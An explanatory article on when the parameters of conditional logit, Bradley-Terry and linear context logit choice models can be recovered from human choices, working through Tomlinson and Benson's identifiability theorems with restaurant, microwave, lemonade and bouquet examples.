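# When can the parameters of a context-dependent logit model be recovered from human choices?

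## What does it mean to recover the parameters of a choice model?

A discrete choice model is a formula for the probability that a person picks each option from a short list. Transport economists use these models to forecast how many commuters will take the train, and marketers use them to forecast how a new product will affect sales of existing ones. AI developers use them to turn people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers into numerical scores for training. The formula's parameters are unknown numbers that an analyst estimates from the choices people made.

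Analysts often want to know the parameters themselves. For example, they may use the weight on price to measure how much people care about price. This is safe only if the choices determine the weight. Sometimes no number of choices can do so, because two quite different weights lead to exactly the same behaviour. The risk is greater in context-dependent models, where the list of options itself changes what people care about, because these models have many more parameters. The basic ideas are easiest to see in the plain model without context.

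### The conditional logit and its pairwise case

A person picks one option from a choice set C. Each option i has a feature vector x_i, a list of d numbers that describes it. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson and Benson, 2020) uses four imaginary restaurants with three features, each on a scale centred at zero. The last column of the table gives each restaurant's score for a diner who puts a weight of −1 on price, 1 on speed and 1 on wine.

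| Restaurant | Price | Service speed | Wine selection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burger Express | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Quick Taco | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Steak Deluxe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Château Caviar | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |

The score is a weighted sum of the features, θᵀx_i, where θ is the list of weights. In the conditional logit the weights are fixed, and an option's choice probability is proportional to the exponential of its score:

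Pr(i, C) = exp(θᵀx_i) / Σ_{j∈C} exp(θᵀx_j)

This diner chooses Burger Express with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 88%, when the only other option is Quick Taco. When all four restaurants are available, the probability drops to about 78%.

One way to derive the formula above is to assume that the diner adds fresh random noise to every score and picks the option with the highest total. The noise must follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve. The spread of the noise is fixed by convention, so the weights are measured relative to it. A second diner with the same tastes but twice as much noise would have weights half as large.

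The logit model for choice sets of size two, or pairwise comparisons, is called the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each option has a score u_i, and the log-odds of preferring i to j equal the difference u_i − u_j. The scores may be computed from features, as with the restaurants, or each option may have a separate score of its own. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, call the model the de facto standard for learning utilities from pairwise preferences, and note that a single choice shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. In the Bradley-Terry model, the stronger the preference, the more often the higher-scoring option is chosen. If the two scores differ by 2, it is chosen 88% of the time.

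### A property that people violate

The odds of choosing Burger Express over Quick Taco are 7.4 to 1, both when they are the only two options and when they are among the four restaurants. The odds stay the same because the two probabilities within each set have the same denominator, which cancels in their ratio and leaves exp(θᵀ(x_i − x_j)). Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the property that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are present.

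IIA lets an analyst infer many choice probabilities from little data. In *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019) give the example of three items with choice probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Under IIA, the analyst can calculate every pairwise probability from the ratios of these numbers, so the first item must be chosen over the second with probability 8/9. Without IIA, the same three numbers are compatible with any pairwise probabilities.

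People do not always behave this way. A change in someone's relative preferences caused by the composition of the choice set is called a context effect. The best known example is asymmetric dominance, in which an added option is plainly worse than one of the existing options but not the other. Huber, Payne and Puto (1981), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked business students to choose between a beer at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50 and one at $2.60 with a rating of 70. With only these two options, 43% chose the cheaper beer. When a third beer was added at $1.80 with a rating of 40, the cheaper beer's share was 63%. Across six kinds of product, only about 2% of people chose the inferior option, yet its presence raised the share of the option it was meant to help in 10 of 12 cases, by 7 percentage points on average. The effect also depended on the inferior option's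 price and quality. When the third beer was instead $2.20 with a rating of 40, the cheaper beer's share was 35%, lower than the 43% it had with no third beer.

A later experiment, in Simonson and Tversky's *Choice in Context* (1992), provides a complete set of choice shares. One group of 60 people chose between two microwave ovens from a catalogue, a small Emerson and a mid-sized Panasonic, both at 35% off. Another group of 60 could also choose a larger Panasonic at 10% off.

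| Oven | Share with two on offer | Share with three on offer | Share with three if IIA held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson | 57% | 27% | 50% |
| Mid-sized Panasonic | 43% | 60% | 37% |
| Large Panasonic | – | 13% | 13% |

The last column shows how the 87% who did not choose the large oven would have split in the old proportion of 57 to 43. In fact, most of them chose the oven that had been less popular before.

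Each group contained many people, and the odds between two options can shift in a group whose members have different tastes, even if every member obeys IIA. But adding an option cannot *raise* an existing option's share in such a group, so differing tastes alone cannot explain why the mid-sized Panasonic's share rose from 43% to 60%. Researchers disagree about how common such effects are outside the laboratory. According to *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), they typically vanish when people taste the drink, or see a photograph of the hotel room instead of a quality number. But Simonson and Tversky found a shift with rolls of paper towel that people could handle. These effects matter to a modeller even if they are rare, because a conditional logit cannot represent violations of IIA.

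### What "identifiable" means

A model is *identifiable* from a dataset if no two different parameter settings give the same choice probabilities on every choice set in the data. Tomlinson and Benson use this definition, following Seshadri and colleagues. Fang and colleagues remark that much of the Bradley-Terry literature assumes identifiability without defining it, and their own definition also depends on which comparisons were made. A model such as the conditional logit can therefore be identifiable from one collection of choice sets and not from another.

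Suppose the data in the diner example contain only choices between Burger Express and Quick Taco, which both have a price of −1. Changing the weight on price from −1 to −5, or to +100, moves both scores by the same amount, so the burger still wins 88% of the time. With data from a million more diners facing the same two restaurants, the analyst could estimate that 88% very accurately but still learn nothing about the weight on price. Identifiability assumes the choice probabilities are known exactly, as they would be with unlimited data. The error from estimating them with a finite sample is a separate problem.

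Even when the parameters are identifiable, an estimate may not exist. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose that only the score gap between the two restaurants is unknown. The choice probability determines this gap, so the gap is identifiable. But if ten diners choose, all ten take the burger with probability 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%. A larger gap then always fits better than a smaller one, so there is no finite best estimate. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, state the exact requirement for pairwise data, which goes back to Zermelo and to Lester Ford in 1957. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in the first group must have beaten some item in the second. Whether the data meet this requirement depends on which items won, which the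 analyst learns only after people choose, whereas identifiability depends on which sets people faced.

A standard way to keep estimates from diverging is to add a ridge penalty, which discourages large parameter values. Fang and colleagues note that this yields a single finite estimate whatever the outcomes. Because it does so even when the data don't constrain a parameter at all, getting a single finite estimate is not evidence of identifiability.

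The model may also be false. For example, three options might beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, each winning 70% of the time against the next. Each win has log-odds of 0.85, so the three add up to 2.54 around the circle. Under the Bradley-Terry model they must add up to zero, because each is a difference between two scores and the scores cancel. The model fits best when all three scores are equal, which predicts 50% for every pair. Setting one score to zero makes this answer unique, but it is still wrong about every comparison. Fang and colleagues attribute the problem to a shortage of free parameters, since with ten options the model has only nine to match 45 pairwise probabilities.

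### Turning probabilities into linear equations

Checking the definition directly would mean comparing all possible parameter settings, each of which enters the probabilities through exponentials and a messy denominator. A change of variable removes both. For an option i in a choice set C, Seshadri and colleagues define the log-ratio

β_(i,C) = log [ Pr(i, C) / (geometric mean of the probabilities in C) ]

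where the geometric mean of |C| probabilities is the |C|-th root of their product. A positive log-ratio marks an option that is more popular than is typical for its set. For the three ovens, with shares of 0.27, 0.60 and 0.13, the geometric mean is 0.276 and the log-ratios are −0.02, 0.78 and −0.75.

Converting probabilities to log-ratios loses no information. We recover each probability by dividing the exponential of its log-ratio by the sum of the exponentials over the set. This works because each exponential is a probability divided by the same geometric mean, which cancels, and the probabilities sum to one. For the ovens, the exponentials are 0.98, 2.17 and 0.47, which sum to 3.62, so the divisions return 27%, 60% and 13%. Probabilities in a set sum to one and log-ratios sum to zero, so a set of size |C| has |C| − 1 independent values in either form. (The logarithm requires every probability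 to be above zero, which is always true in a logit.) Two parameter settings therefore give the same probabilities exactly when they give the same log-ratios.

The gain comes when the conditional logit goes in. The logarithm of Pr(i, C) is θᵀx_i minus the logarithm of the denominator. The average of these logarithms over the set is θᵀx_C minus the same term, where x_C is the mean feature vector, the average of the feature vectors in C. Subtract the average, and the denominator is gone:

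β_(i,C) = θᵀ(x_i − x_C)

This equation is linear in the weights, and there is one for every option in every choice set. Tomlinson and Benson prove a more general version for the linear context logit, in which the weights shift with x_C. The plain logit is the case where the shift is zero.

### When the weights of a plain logit are recoverable

Together, the equations form a linear system in which the design matrix, whose rows are the differences x_i − x_C, times the unknown θ equals the vector of log-ratios. This system has at most one solution exactly when the rows span all d dimensions, meaning that every list of d numbers is some weighted sum of the rows. **The conditional logit is therefore identifiable exactly when the differences x_i − x_C, taken over all options in all choice sets, span all d dimensions.** If they do not, some direction v is perpendicular to every row, and adding any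 multiple of v to θ changes no probability.

In the restaurant example, the analyst now does not know the weights. With two options, x_i − x_C is half the difference between them, so we can use that difference directly.

- Burger Express minus Quick Taco is (0, 1, 1), and the log-odds are 2. Hence the weights on speed and wine sum to 2. Neither is known separately, because in this pair the burger place is better on both by the same amount.
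- Steak Deluxe minus Château Caviar is (0, 3, −1), also with log-odds of 2. Three times the speed weight minus the wine weight is 2, which together with the first equation makes both weights 1.
- Burger Express minus Steak Deluxe is (−2, 2, −2), again with log-odds of 2. With speed and wine known, the price weight has to be −1.

The price weight is still unknown after the first two pairs, even though they include two cheap restaurants and two expensive ones, because the restaurants within each pair have the same price. **The weight of a feature that never varies within a choice set can't be recovered**, since the feature adds the same amount to every score in the set and cancels out of the choice probabilities. Other examples are the chooser's own age and the price of anything in a shop where everything costs a dollar. Variation within sets is necessary but not sufficient. Speed and wine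 both varied in the first pair, but they varied together, so only the sum of their weights could be recovered.

### Options without features

Often the options have no features, only names, as with chess players or competing chatbots, and each of the n options has its own score. The same algebra applies if option i gets a feature vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, so that the weights are the scores. The entries of every difference then sum to zero, so the rows can never span all n dimensions. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the choice probabilities. The data can therefore determine at most n − 1 numbers, the gaps between scores, and the analyst has to fix the zero point with a constraint, for instance that the scores sum to zero. The choice of constraint is harmless. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows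 that even whether a finite estimate exists does not depend on the constraint, as long as it rules out a common shift.

How many of the n − 1 gaps between scores can be recovered depends on which options appeared together. The comparison graph has a dot for each option and a line between any two that appeared in the same choice set. It is connected if one can travel from any dot to any other along the lines. If two chess clubs never play each other, their members' results determine the gaps inside each club, but adding 500 to every score in the first club would not change the outcome probabilities of any game that took place. With two separate clusters, n − 2 gaps are recoverable, and with three clusters, n − 3. Bong and Rinaldo note that no amount of data will resolve the ranking between disconnected clusters.

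A single pairing between the clubs is enough to solve this problem. If a player from one club plays a player from the other, the probability that the first wins determines the gap between their scores, and therefore every other gap between the clubs' players. **Without features, scores are recoverable up to a common constant if and only if the comparison graph is connected.** Han, Luo and Xu (2026) note in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that, for a connected graph with a fixed number of options, the maximum-likelihood scores converge on the true ones as the number of comparisons between each compared pair grows. If the clubs play only a few games against each other, the estimate of the gap between them will be poor.

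### Three points on a line, or not

With features, whether a single choice set suffices depends on where its options lie relative to each other in feature space. Three options with two features are three points on a plane. If they form a triangle, the two sides that meet at any corner point in different directions, and combining moves in those directions can reach every point on the plane. If the three points lie on one line, such moves reach only points on that line. The corners of a triangle are *affinely independent*. In general, vectors are affinely independent if their differences from any one of them are linearly independent, that is, if none of the differences is a weighted sum of the others. Only the relative positions of the points matter, not where the origin of the scales lies. A plane can contain at most three affinely independent points, and a space of d dimensions at most d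 + 1.

One choice set with d + 1 affinely independent options is therefore enough to identify a plain logit with d features. The model can also be identified by pooling differences from separate sets, as with the three pairs of restaurants.

Plotted by size and discounted price, the three ovens form a triangle. They measured 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1 cubic feet and cost about $71.50, $117 and $180. Had the largest cost $162.50, all three would have been on one line, and their shares could not have determined both weights. At the actual prices, the shares of 27%, 60% and 13% give weights of about 22.8 per cubic foot and −0.133 per dollar. The fit is exact because there are two free weights and only two independent shares. However, the same weights predict that the mid-sized Panasonic would take 69% when offered with only the Emerson, but it actually took 43%. No conditional logit can match the shares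 from both choice sets. To match both, the weights would have to change with the choice set, as they do in the linear context logit.

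## When exactly can a linear context logit be recovered?

The linear context logit (LCL) is a conditional logit whose weights depend on the choice set C. Tomlinson and Benson derive it from the most general such model, in which the weights are θ + F(C) and F can be any function. With no limits on F, each choice set could have its own weights, and choices from one set would give no information about the weights for any other. They use three assumptions to restrict F.

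### From any context effect to a linear one

The first assumption is that the effects of the options add up. Each option j shifts the weights by an amount f(x_j) that depends only on its own features. A steakhouse therefore has the same effect on a diner's priorities whether or not a taco place is also on the list. Real context effects may depend on which options appear together, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of options, and a dataset rarely contains every possible choice set, so an analyst could seldom estimate these effects.

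The second assumption is dilution. One steakhouse among thirty restaurants should matter less than one steakhouse among two, so Tomlinson and Benson divide the sum by the number of options. F(C) is then the average of f(x_j) over the set.

Finally, they assume that f is linear, which means f(x_j) = A x_j for some matrix A with d rows and d columns. The average of A x_j is A times the average of x_j, so F(C) = A x_C, and the choice probability is

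Pr(i, C) = exp((θ + A x_C)ᵀx_i) / Σ_{j∈C} exp((θ + A x_C)ᵀx_j)

The choice set affects the weights only through its mean feature vector x_C. For example, two mid-priced restaurants can have the same mean price as a cheap one and an expensive one. If the means of the other features also match, the model uses the same weights for both pairs. The LCL is less flexible than newer models such as *DeepHalo* (2026), which drop the linearity and use a neural network to compute each option's utility from the features of the options on offer, but each of the LCL's parameters has a direct meaning.

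With d features, the LCL has d² + d parameters, d² in A and d in θ, which makes 12 for three features and 110 for ten. The entry A_pq is the change in the weight on feature p when the mean of feature q rises by one unit. When Tomlinson and Benson fitted the model to hotel searches on Expedia, the entry for the effect of star ratings on the price weight was 0.15, meaning that people were less put off by high prices when the hotels on their screen had more stars. Each diagonal entry is the effect of a feature's mean on that feature's own weight. A negative one fits the similarity effect, in which similar options split the choices of the people who like them, and a positive one fits asymmetric dominance. If every entry of A is zero, the LCL is a plain conditional logit.

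In the restaurant example, the diner cares more about speed when the restaurants are cheap and more about wine when they are expensive. Tomlinson and Benson express this with two non-zero entries.

| Change in the weight on | per unit of mean price | per unit of mean speed | per unit of mean wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wine | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With θ = (−1, 1, 1) as before, the weights and the resulting choices are as follows.

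| Choice set | Mean feature vector | Weights on price, speed, wine | Most likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger Express, Quick Taco | (−1, 1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 2, 0) | Burger Express, 88% |
| Burger Express, Steak Deluxe | (0, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 1) | Burger Express, 88% |
| Steak Deluxe, Château Caviar | (1, −1.5, 1.5) | (−1, 0, 2) | Château Caviar, 88% |
| All four | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, 1) | Burger Express, 78% |

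When only the two expensive restaurants are available, the diner chooses Château Caviar over Steak Deluxe by 7.4 to 1. When all four are available, those odds are reversed. A conditional logit cannot produce this change.

### Two stories about the same ovens

The LCL can also match the microwave oven shares from both of Simonson and Tversky's groups, but many different parameter values do so. In the group that saw three ovens, the weights had to be about 22.8 per cubic foot and −0.133 per dollar. In the group that saw two, the 57% and 43% shares provide only one equation for two weights.

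One solution keeps the price weight at −0.133 in both groups and raises the size weight from 19.2 to 22.8 when the large oven is added, which would mean that the large oven made people care more about size. Another solution keeps the size weight at 22.8 and moves the price weight from −0.157 to −0.133, which would mean that the large oven made people care less about price. Both reproduce all five shares exactly. Even if we knew which weight had changed, we couldn't attribute the change to the mean size or the mean price, because adding the large oven raised both. The two choice sets give only three independent equations for the six parameters of an LCL with two features.

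### One feature, two unknowns

With a single feature, θ and A are each a single number, and we can solve for them by hand. Suppose a café sells lemonades that differ only in sugar, and let the feature be the number of spoonfuls above the usual recipe. The log-odds of choosing the sweeter of two lemonades equal the weight on sugar, θ + A x_C, times the difference in sugar.

When the options are 0 and 2, suppose 73% of customers choose the sweeter one, which is a log-odds of 1.0. When the options are 2 and 4, suppose 45% do, a log-odds of −0.2. The mean sugar is 1 in the first pair and 3 in the second, so

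2(θ + A) = 1.0

2(θ + 3A) = −0.2

The weight on sugar is 0.5 in the first pair and −0.1 in the second. It falls by 0.6 while the mean rises by 2, so A = −0.3 and therefore θ = 0.8.

If the second pair is instead −1 and 3, the lemonades are further apart, but their mean is again 1. The equation becomes 4(θ + A) = 2.0, which is the first equation doubled, so the data determine only the sum θ + A = 0.5. One solution is θ = 0.8 and A = −0.3. Another is θ = 0.5 and A = 0, which would mean that context has no effect, and a third is θ = −0.5 and A = 1, which would mean that context has a strong effect in the opposite direction. All three solutions predict that 73% choose the sweeter lemonade in the first pair and 88% in the second. For the pair 2 and 4, however, they predict 45%, 73% and 99% respectively.

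### The exact condition

With more features, the equations are harder to inspect by eye. Tomlinson and Benson's Theorem 4.1 is a test that covers every case:

**A linear context logit with d features is identifiable from a dataset if and only if the vectors [x_C; 1] ⊗ (x_i − x_C), taken over every choice set C in the data and every option i in C, span all d² + d dimensions.**

Here [x_C; 1] is the mean feature vector with an extra 1 at the end, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies the second vector by each entry of the first in turn and joins the results end to end. For Burger Express in the pair with Quick Taco, the first vector is (−1, 1.5, −1.5, 1) and the second, x_i − x_C, is (0, 0.5, 0.5). Their product has 4 × 3 = 12 entries, one for each parameter of the model.

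| Entry of [x_C; 1] | Entry times (0, 0.5, 0.5) | Matching parameters | Their values in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, −0.5, −0.5) | effects of mean price | (0, −1, 1) |
| 1.5 | (0, 0.75, 0.75) | effects of mean speed | (0, 0, 0) |
| −1.5 | (0, −0.75, −0.75) | effects of mean wine | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | θ | (−1, 1, 1) |

Multiplying each of the 12 numbers by its parameter and adding the results gives 1. This is Burger Express's log-ratio, which is half its log-odds of 2 over Quick Taco. The first number in every block is zero because the two restaurants have the same price, so comparing them gives no information about the price weight or how context affects it.

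For the lemonades, the product has only two entries, x_C(x_i − x_C) and x_i − x_C. The sweeter lemonade has the vector (1, 1) in the pair 0 and 2, and (3, 1) in the pair 2 and 4. These two vectors span two dimensions because they point in different directions. In the pair −1 and 3, the vector is (2, 2), which points in the same direction as (1, 1).

### Why the condition is exact

The proof extends the argument for the plain logit, and its first step is almost free. Within any one choice set, the weights θ + A x_C are constant, so the LCL behaves there like a plain logit with those weights. The denominator cancels from the log-ratio as before, and what remains is

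β_(i,C) = (θ + A x_C)ᵀ(x_i − x_C)

The second step is to separate the unknown parameters from the known features. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives one term for each parameter. The term for θ_p is θ_p times the p-th entry of x_i − x_C. The term for A_pq is A_pq times the p-th entry of x_i − x_C times the q-th entry of x_C. Each term is an unknown parameter times a number that the analyst can compute from the features. The log-ratios are therefore linear in the parameters, even though the model multiplies features by other features.

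The Kronecker product puts these known numbers in a convenient order. Write [A θ] for the matrix A with θ attached as an extra column. Multiplying it by [x_C; 1] gives A x_C + θ, which is the weight vector. Let vec(M) be the list made by stacking the columns of a matrix M on top of each other. For any vectors x and y of suitable length,

xᵀM y = (y ⊗ x)ᵀ vec(M)

because both sides are the sum of M_pq x_p y_q over all rows p and columns q. With M = [A θ], x = x_i − x_C and y = [x_C; 1], this becomes

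β_(i,C) = ([x_C; 1] ⊗ (x_i − x_C))ᵀ vec([A θ])

Each option in each choice set gives one such equation. The third step is to stack these equations into a single linear system. The rows of its design matrix are the Kronecker products, and it has d² + d columns, one for each parameter.

If people's choices follow an LCL, the true parameters solve this system. As with the plain logit, they are the only solution exactly when the design matrix has full column rank, which here is d² + d.

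The last d entries of each row are x_i − x_C, which is the row of the plain logit. Data that identify an LCL therefore also identify a plain logit with the same features. The reverse is false, because the lemonade pairs with a common mean would identify the plain logit but not the LCL.

The design matrix contains only features, so an experimenter can compute its rank before anyone makes a choice, and add or change choice sets if the rank is too low. Tomlinson and Benson also compute the rank for existing datasets and find it high enough in most.

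### A matrix that no diner could reveal

Counting equations cannot replace computing the rank. The four restaurants can form 11 choice sets of two or more. A set of size |C| gives |C| − 1 independent log-ratios, so the six pairs, four triples and one full list give 17 equations for 12 parameters. Even if an analyst knew the choice probabilities in all 11 sets, this surplus of equations would not guarantee that the diner's matrix could be recovered.

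The rank is 11. With the same θ, the following matrix gives exactly the same choice probabilities as the original on all 11 choice sets.

| Change in the weight on | per unit of mean price | per unit of mean speed | per unit of mean wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −10 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wine | 7 | −1 | −5 |

Under the first matrix, the average price has no effect on how much the diner minds high prices, while under the second it has a very large effect. Yet replacing the first matrix with the second lowers every restaurant's score by 1 in any pair and by 1/3 in any triple, and leaves the scores on the full list unchanged. Since all the scores within a set change by the same amount, the choice probabilities stay the same.

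This happens because x_C is an average over all the options in the set, including the one whose score the analyst is computing, so each restaurant influences its own score. With only four affinely independent restaurants and three features, the matrix can give each restaurant a separate effect on itself, of the same size for all four. A restaurant is always on the list when someone can choose it, so this self-effect adds the same amount to every score and cancels out, and the analyst cannot learn its size from choices among these four restaurants.

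Pairing Burger Express with a fifth restaurant solves the problem. The new restaurant is average in every respect, with the feature vector (0, 0, 0). The diner chooses Burger Express from this pair 97% of the time under the first matrix and 88% under the second. Adding this comparison to the 11 choice sets raises the rank to 12, which makes all the parameters identifiable.

### What θ means depends on where zero is

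The weights are θ + A x_C, so θ is the weight vector when the choice set's mean feature vector, x_C, is zero. For the restaurants, that set is the full list of four, since the features are on scales centred at zero. For the lemonades, θ = 0.8 is the weight on sugar when the options, on average, match the usual recipe.

The analyst chooses the zero point, and a different choice gives a different θ. If we subtract a fixed vector c from every feature vector, then

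θ + A x_C = (θ + A c) + A(x_C − c)

so the new θ is θ + A c, while A is the same as before. Suppose the café measures sugar from its sweetest lemonade instead of from the usual recipe, so that c = 4. The new θ is 0.8 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.4. The sign has flipped, although every customer behaves exactly as before. "Do people like sugar?" has no answer in this model until someone specifies the other options. In a plain logit the issue doesn't arise, because A is zero and so is A c.

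Recentring does not affect identifiability. It leaves the differences x_i − x_C unchanged, and reversing the shift recovers the old parameters from the new ones, so if one version has a unique solution, the other does too. Changing a feature's units is also reversible, so it cannot make a model identifiable or unidentifiable, but it does change the size of the parameters. Measuring price in cents instead of dollars divides the price weight by 100 and the effect of mean price on that weight by 10,000.

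θ is therefore easiest to interpret when the features' zero point corresponds to a realistic choice set. If price is in raw dollars, θ describes how people choose when the average price in the choice set is zero, which is probably far from anything in the data. Tomlinson and Benson standardise the features in their survey and booking datasets to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Their θ then describes how people choose from a set that is average in every feature, and the entries of A are on comparable scales.

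### The decomposed model

θ is also a restriction on the LCL, because every context effect has to start from it. Tomlinson and Benson illustrate this with four choice sets that have three features. Suppose the weight on the third feature is 3 in a set with mean (1, 0, 0) and 4 in a set with mean (2, 0, 0). Then each unit of the first feature adds 1, and the weight at zero must be 2. If the weight is 5 in a set with mean (0, 1, 0), each unit of the second feature adds 3. The LCL now has no freedom left for a set with mean (0, 2, 0), where the weight has to be 8. If people's actual weight there is 6, no LCL fits them, however well the data determine its parameters.

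The decomposed linear context logit (DLCL) removes the shared starting point. It has one component for each feature. Component k has its own base weights B_k, which change only with the mean of feature k, at a rate A_k. The choice probability is a weighted average of d ordinary logit probabilities:

Pr(i, C) = Σ_k π_k · exp(w_kᵀx_i) / Σ_{j∈C} exp(w_kᵀx_j), where w_k = B_k + A_k (x_C)_k

The shares π_k sum to one and can be read as the proportions of d types of people, each sensitive to a different aspect of the context, or as the weights on one person's mixed motives. Both readings give the same probabilities. Tomlinson and Benson count 2d² + d parameters, which is 21 for three features, compared with 12 in the LCL.

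The motivation came partly from MathOverflow, an online forum for mathematicians. When its users chose whom to interact with, the number of shared contacts mattered more if the available people were popular, and less if they already had many contacts in common with the user. Tomlinson and Benson fitted a straight line to each relationship and got different intercepts. But each line accounts for only one mean. In an LCL, its intercept also includes the effects of all the other means, which are not zero in the data, so the intercepts would be expected to differ even if the LCL were true. The DLCL's better fit to most of their datasets from real social networks is stronger evidence for it, though it also has more parameters than the LCL.

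The proof for the LCL fails at its first step for a mixture, where the probability is a sum of fractions with different denominators. Taking the logarithm of that sum does not cancel the denominators, so the log-ratios are no longer linear in the parameters, and there is no design matrix whose rank an analyst could check.

Taken literally, the definition of identifiability even rules out every DLCL with two or more features. If all the A_k are zero, the components are d plain logits, and swapping the base weights and shares of any two gives a different parameter setting with the same probabilities on every possible choice set. If a component has a share of zero, its weights don't affect the choice probabilities. Identifiability in the DLCL therefore depends on the true parameter values as well as the choice sets, unlike in the LCL, where it depends only on the choice sets. A useful theorem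 for the DLCL would have to state which parameter values are recoverable.

The DLCL is also harder to fit. Its log-likelihood, unlike the LCL's, is not concave, so an algorithm that climbs it can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Tomlinson and Benson fitted the DLCL with two standard algorithms, which often reached different solutions. On the Expedia data, the negative log-likelihood (a measure of misfit, where lower is better) was 837,569 with one and 805,055 with the other. To interpret the parameters, an analyst would need to know both that the best fit is unique and that the algorithm found it.

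### Has anyone solved the decomposed case?

Tomlinson and Benson left the exact conditions for identifiability of the DLCL to future work. They pointed out that these conditions are notoriously complex even for mixtures of plain logits. Grün and Leisch (2008) study that simpler case in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Multinomial Logit Models with Varying and Fixed Effects*. No one appears to have published exact conditions for the DLCL since, but there has been progress on simpler mixtures.

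Much of the work on identifying mixtures of logits concerns options without features. According to Seshadri and colleagues, Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins showed in 2018 that identifying even an equal mixture of two logits requires choice sets of two different sizes. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) proves that identifiability can fail only for a negligible set of parameter values. One might hope for a similar result for the DLCL, but the paper leaves mixtures of more than two logits open. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) covers data with only pairs or only triples, where identifiability is harder to establish.

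The closest recent result is for choices between two options with features. Li, Zhang and Bing (2026), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, study a population with a finite number of types, each with its own weights. They show that the choice probabilities determine the types and their shares if the feature differences between the two options cover every direction and every small size, no type has all-zero weights, and no two types have exactly opposite weights. Opposite weights are a problem because they can cancel out. For example, if half of all raters like long chatbot answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly, every comparison that differs only in length comes out at 50%, just as it would if nobody cared about length. Li and colleagues' result allows more types than features, which an earlier theorem by Auder and colleagues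 ruled out by requiring the types' weight vectors to be linearly independent.

Their theorem does not cover the DLCL, because the DLCL's weights change with the choice set, but it does give a partial answer. Among pairs that share the same mean feature vector m, the weights of component k are constant at B_k + A_k m_k, so the DLCL is an ordinary mixture of the kind that Li and colleagues study. If these pairs cover all small differences around m, the choice probabilities determine each component's share and its weights at m, as long as the components' weight vectors at m all differ and none is zero or the opposite of another.

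We then repeat this at other means, changing one feature's mean at a time. If the shares are all different, we can use them to match each component across means. The component whose weights change when the mean of feature k changes must be component k. Its weights at two values of m_k are two points on the line B_k + A_k m_k, which determine both B_k and A_k. So we can recover the DLCL's parameters from pairs alone if the shares are positive and all different, each component has some context effect, and the conditions on zero and opposite weights hold at every mean used.

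This calculation assumes infinitely many different pairs at each mean, which no real dataset contains. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) considers finitely many choice sets, but places no limit on how tastes vary across the population. Under those conditions, the choices do not determine the distribution of tastes. The DLCL is more restrictive because it has only d components, so a finite list of choice sets may be enough to identify it for most parameter values. It is still unknown which lists would be enough.

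## How many choice sets are needed, and how must they differ?

An experimenter can test any list of choice sets by computing the rank of its design matrix, but a rank that is too low doesn't show what is wrong with the sets. Tomlinson and Benson prove two simpler conditions that are easier to design for, one necessary for identifiability and the other sufficient. Both come from solving for the parameters by hand, first finding the weights in each choice set and then working out how they change from set to set.

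### Recovering six parameters from three choice sets

Suppose a florist sells a standard bouquet with optional extra roses and lilies. A bouquet's feature vector is (extra roses, extra lilies), so (3, 0) is the standard bouquet with three more roses. A linear context logit with two features has six parameters, and the florist tries to recover them from three choice sets.

| Bouquets on offer | Mean feature vector | Log-odds for three more roses | Log-odds for three more lilies | Weights on roses, lilies |
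|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3) | (1, 1) | 1.2 | 0.6 | (0.4, 0.2) |
| (3, 0), (6, 0), (3, 3) | (4, 1) | 0.3 | 1.5 | (0.1, 0.5) |
| (0, 3), (3, 3), (0, 6) | (1, 4) | 1.2 | −0.3 | (0.4, −0.1) |

The log-odds are relative to the first bouquet in each row. In the first set, customers prefer the bouquet with three roses to the standard one by 3.3 to 1, which is a log-odds of 1.2. The two bouquets differ only by three roses, so the weight on roses is 1.2 / 3 = 0.4. The florist finds the other weights in the same way. This works because the model is a plain logit within each set, and the three bouquets in each set form a triangle.

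The florist now knows the weights at three means and needs to find the θ and A for which θ + A x_C gives those weights. From the first set to the second, the mean number of roses rises by 3 while the mean number of lilies stays the same. The weights change by (−0.3, 0.3), so one more rose in the mean changes them by (−0.1, 0.1), which is the first column of A. From the first set to the third, only the mean number of lilies rises, again by 3, and the weights change by (0, −0.3). The second column of A is therefore (0, −0.1). Subtracting both columns from the weights at the mean (1, 1) gives θ = (0.5, 0.2), the weights at a mean of zero.

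When the bouquets on offer have many roses, these customers care less about each rose and more about each lily. They care less about each lily when the bouquets have many lilies.

### A condition that guarantees identifiability

Tomlinson and Benson's Proposition 4.6 applies the florist's method to any number of features:

**A linear context logit with d features is identifiable if the data contain d + 1 choice sets with affinely independent mean feature vectors, and each of these sets contains d + 1 options with affinely independent feature vectors.**

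The first stage of the proof is to find the weights θ_C = θ + A x_C in each of the d + 1 choice sets C. As in the florist example, each set can be treated as a plain logit, and its d + 1 affinely independent options are enough to determine all d weights.

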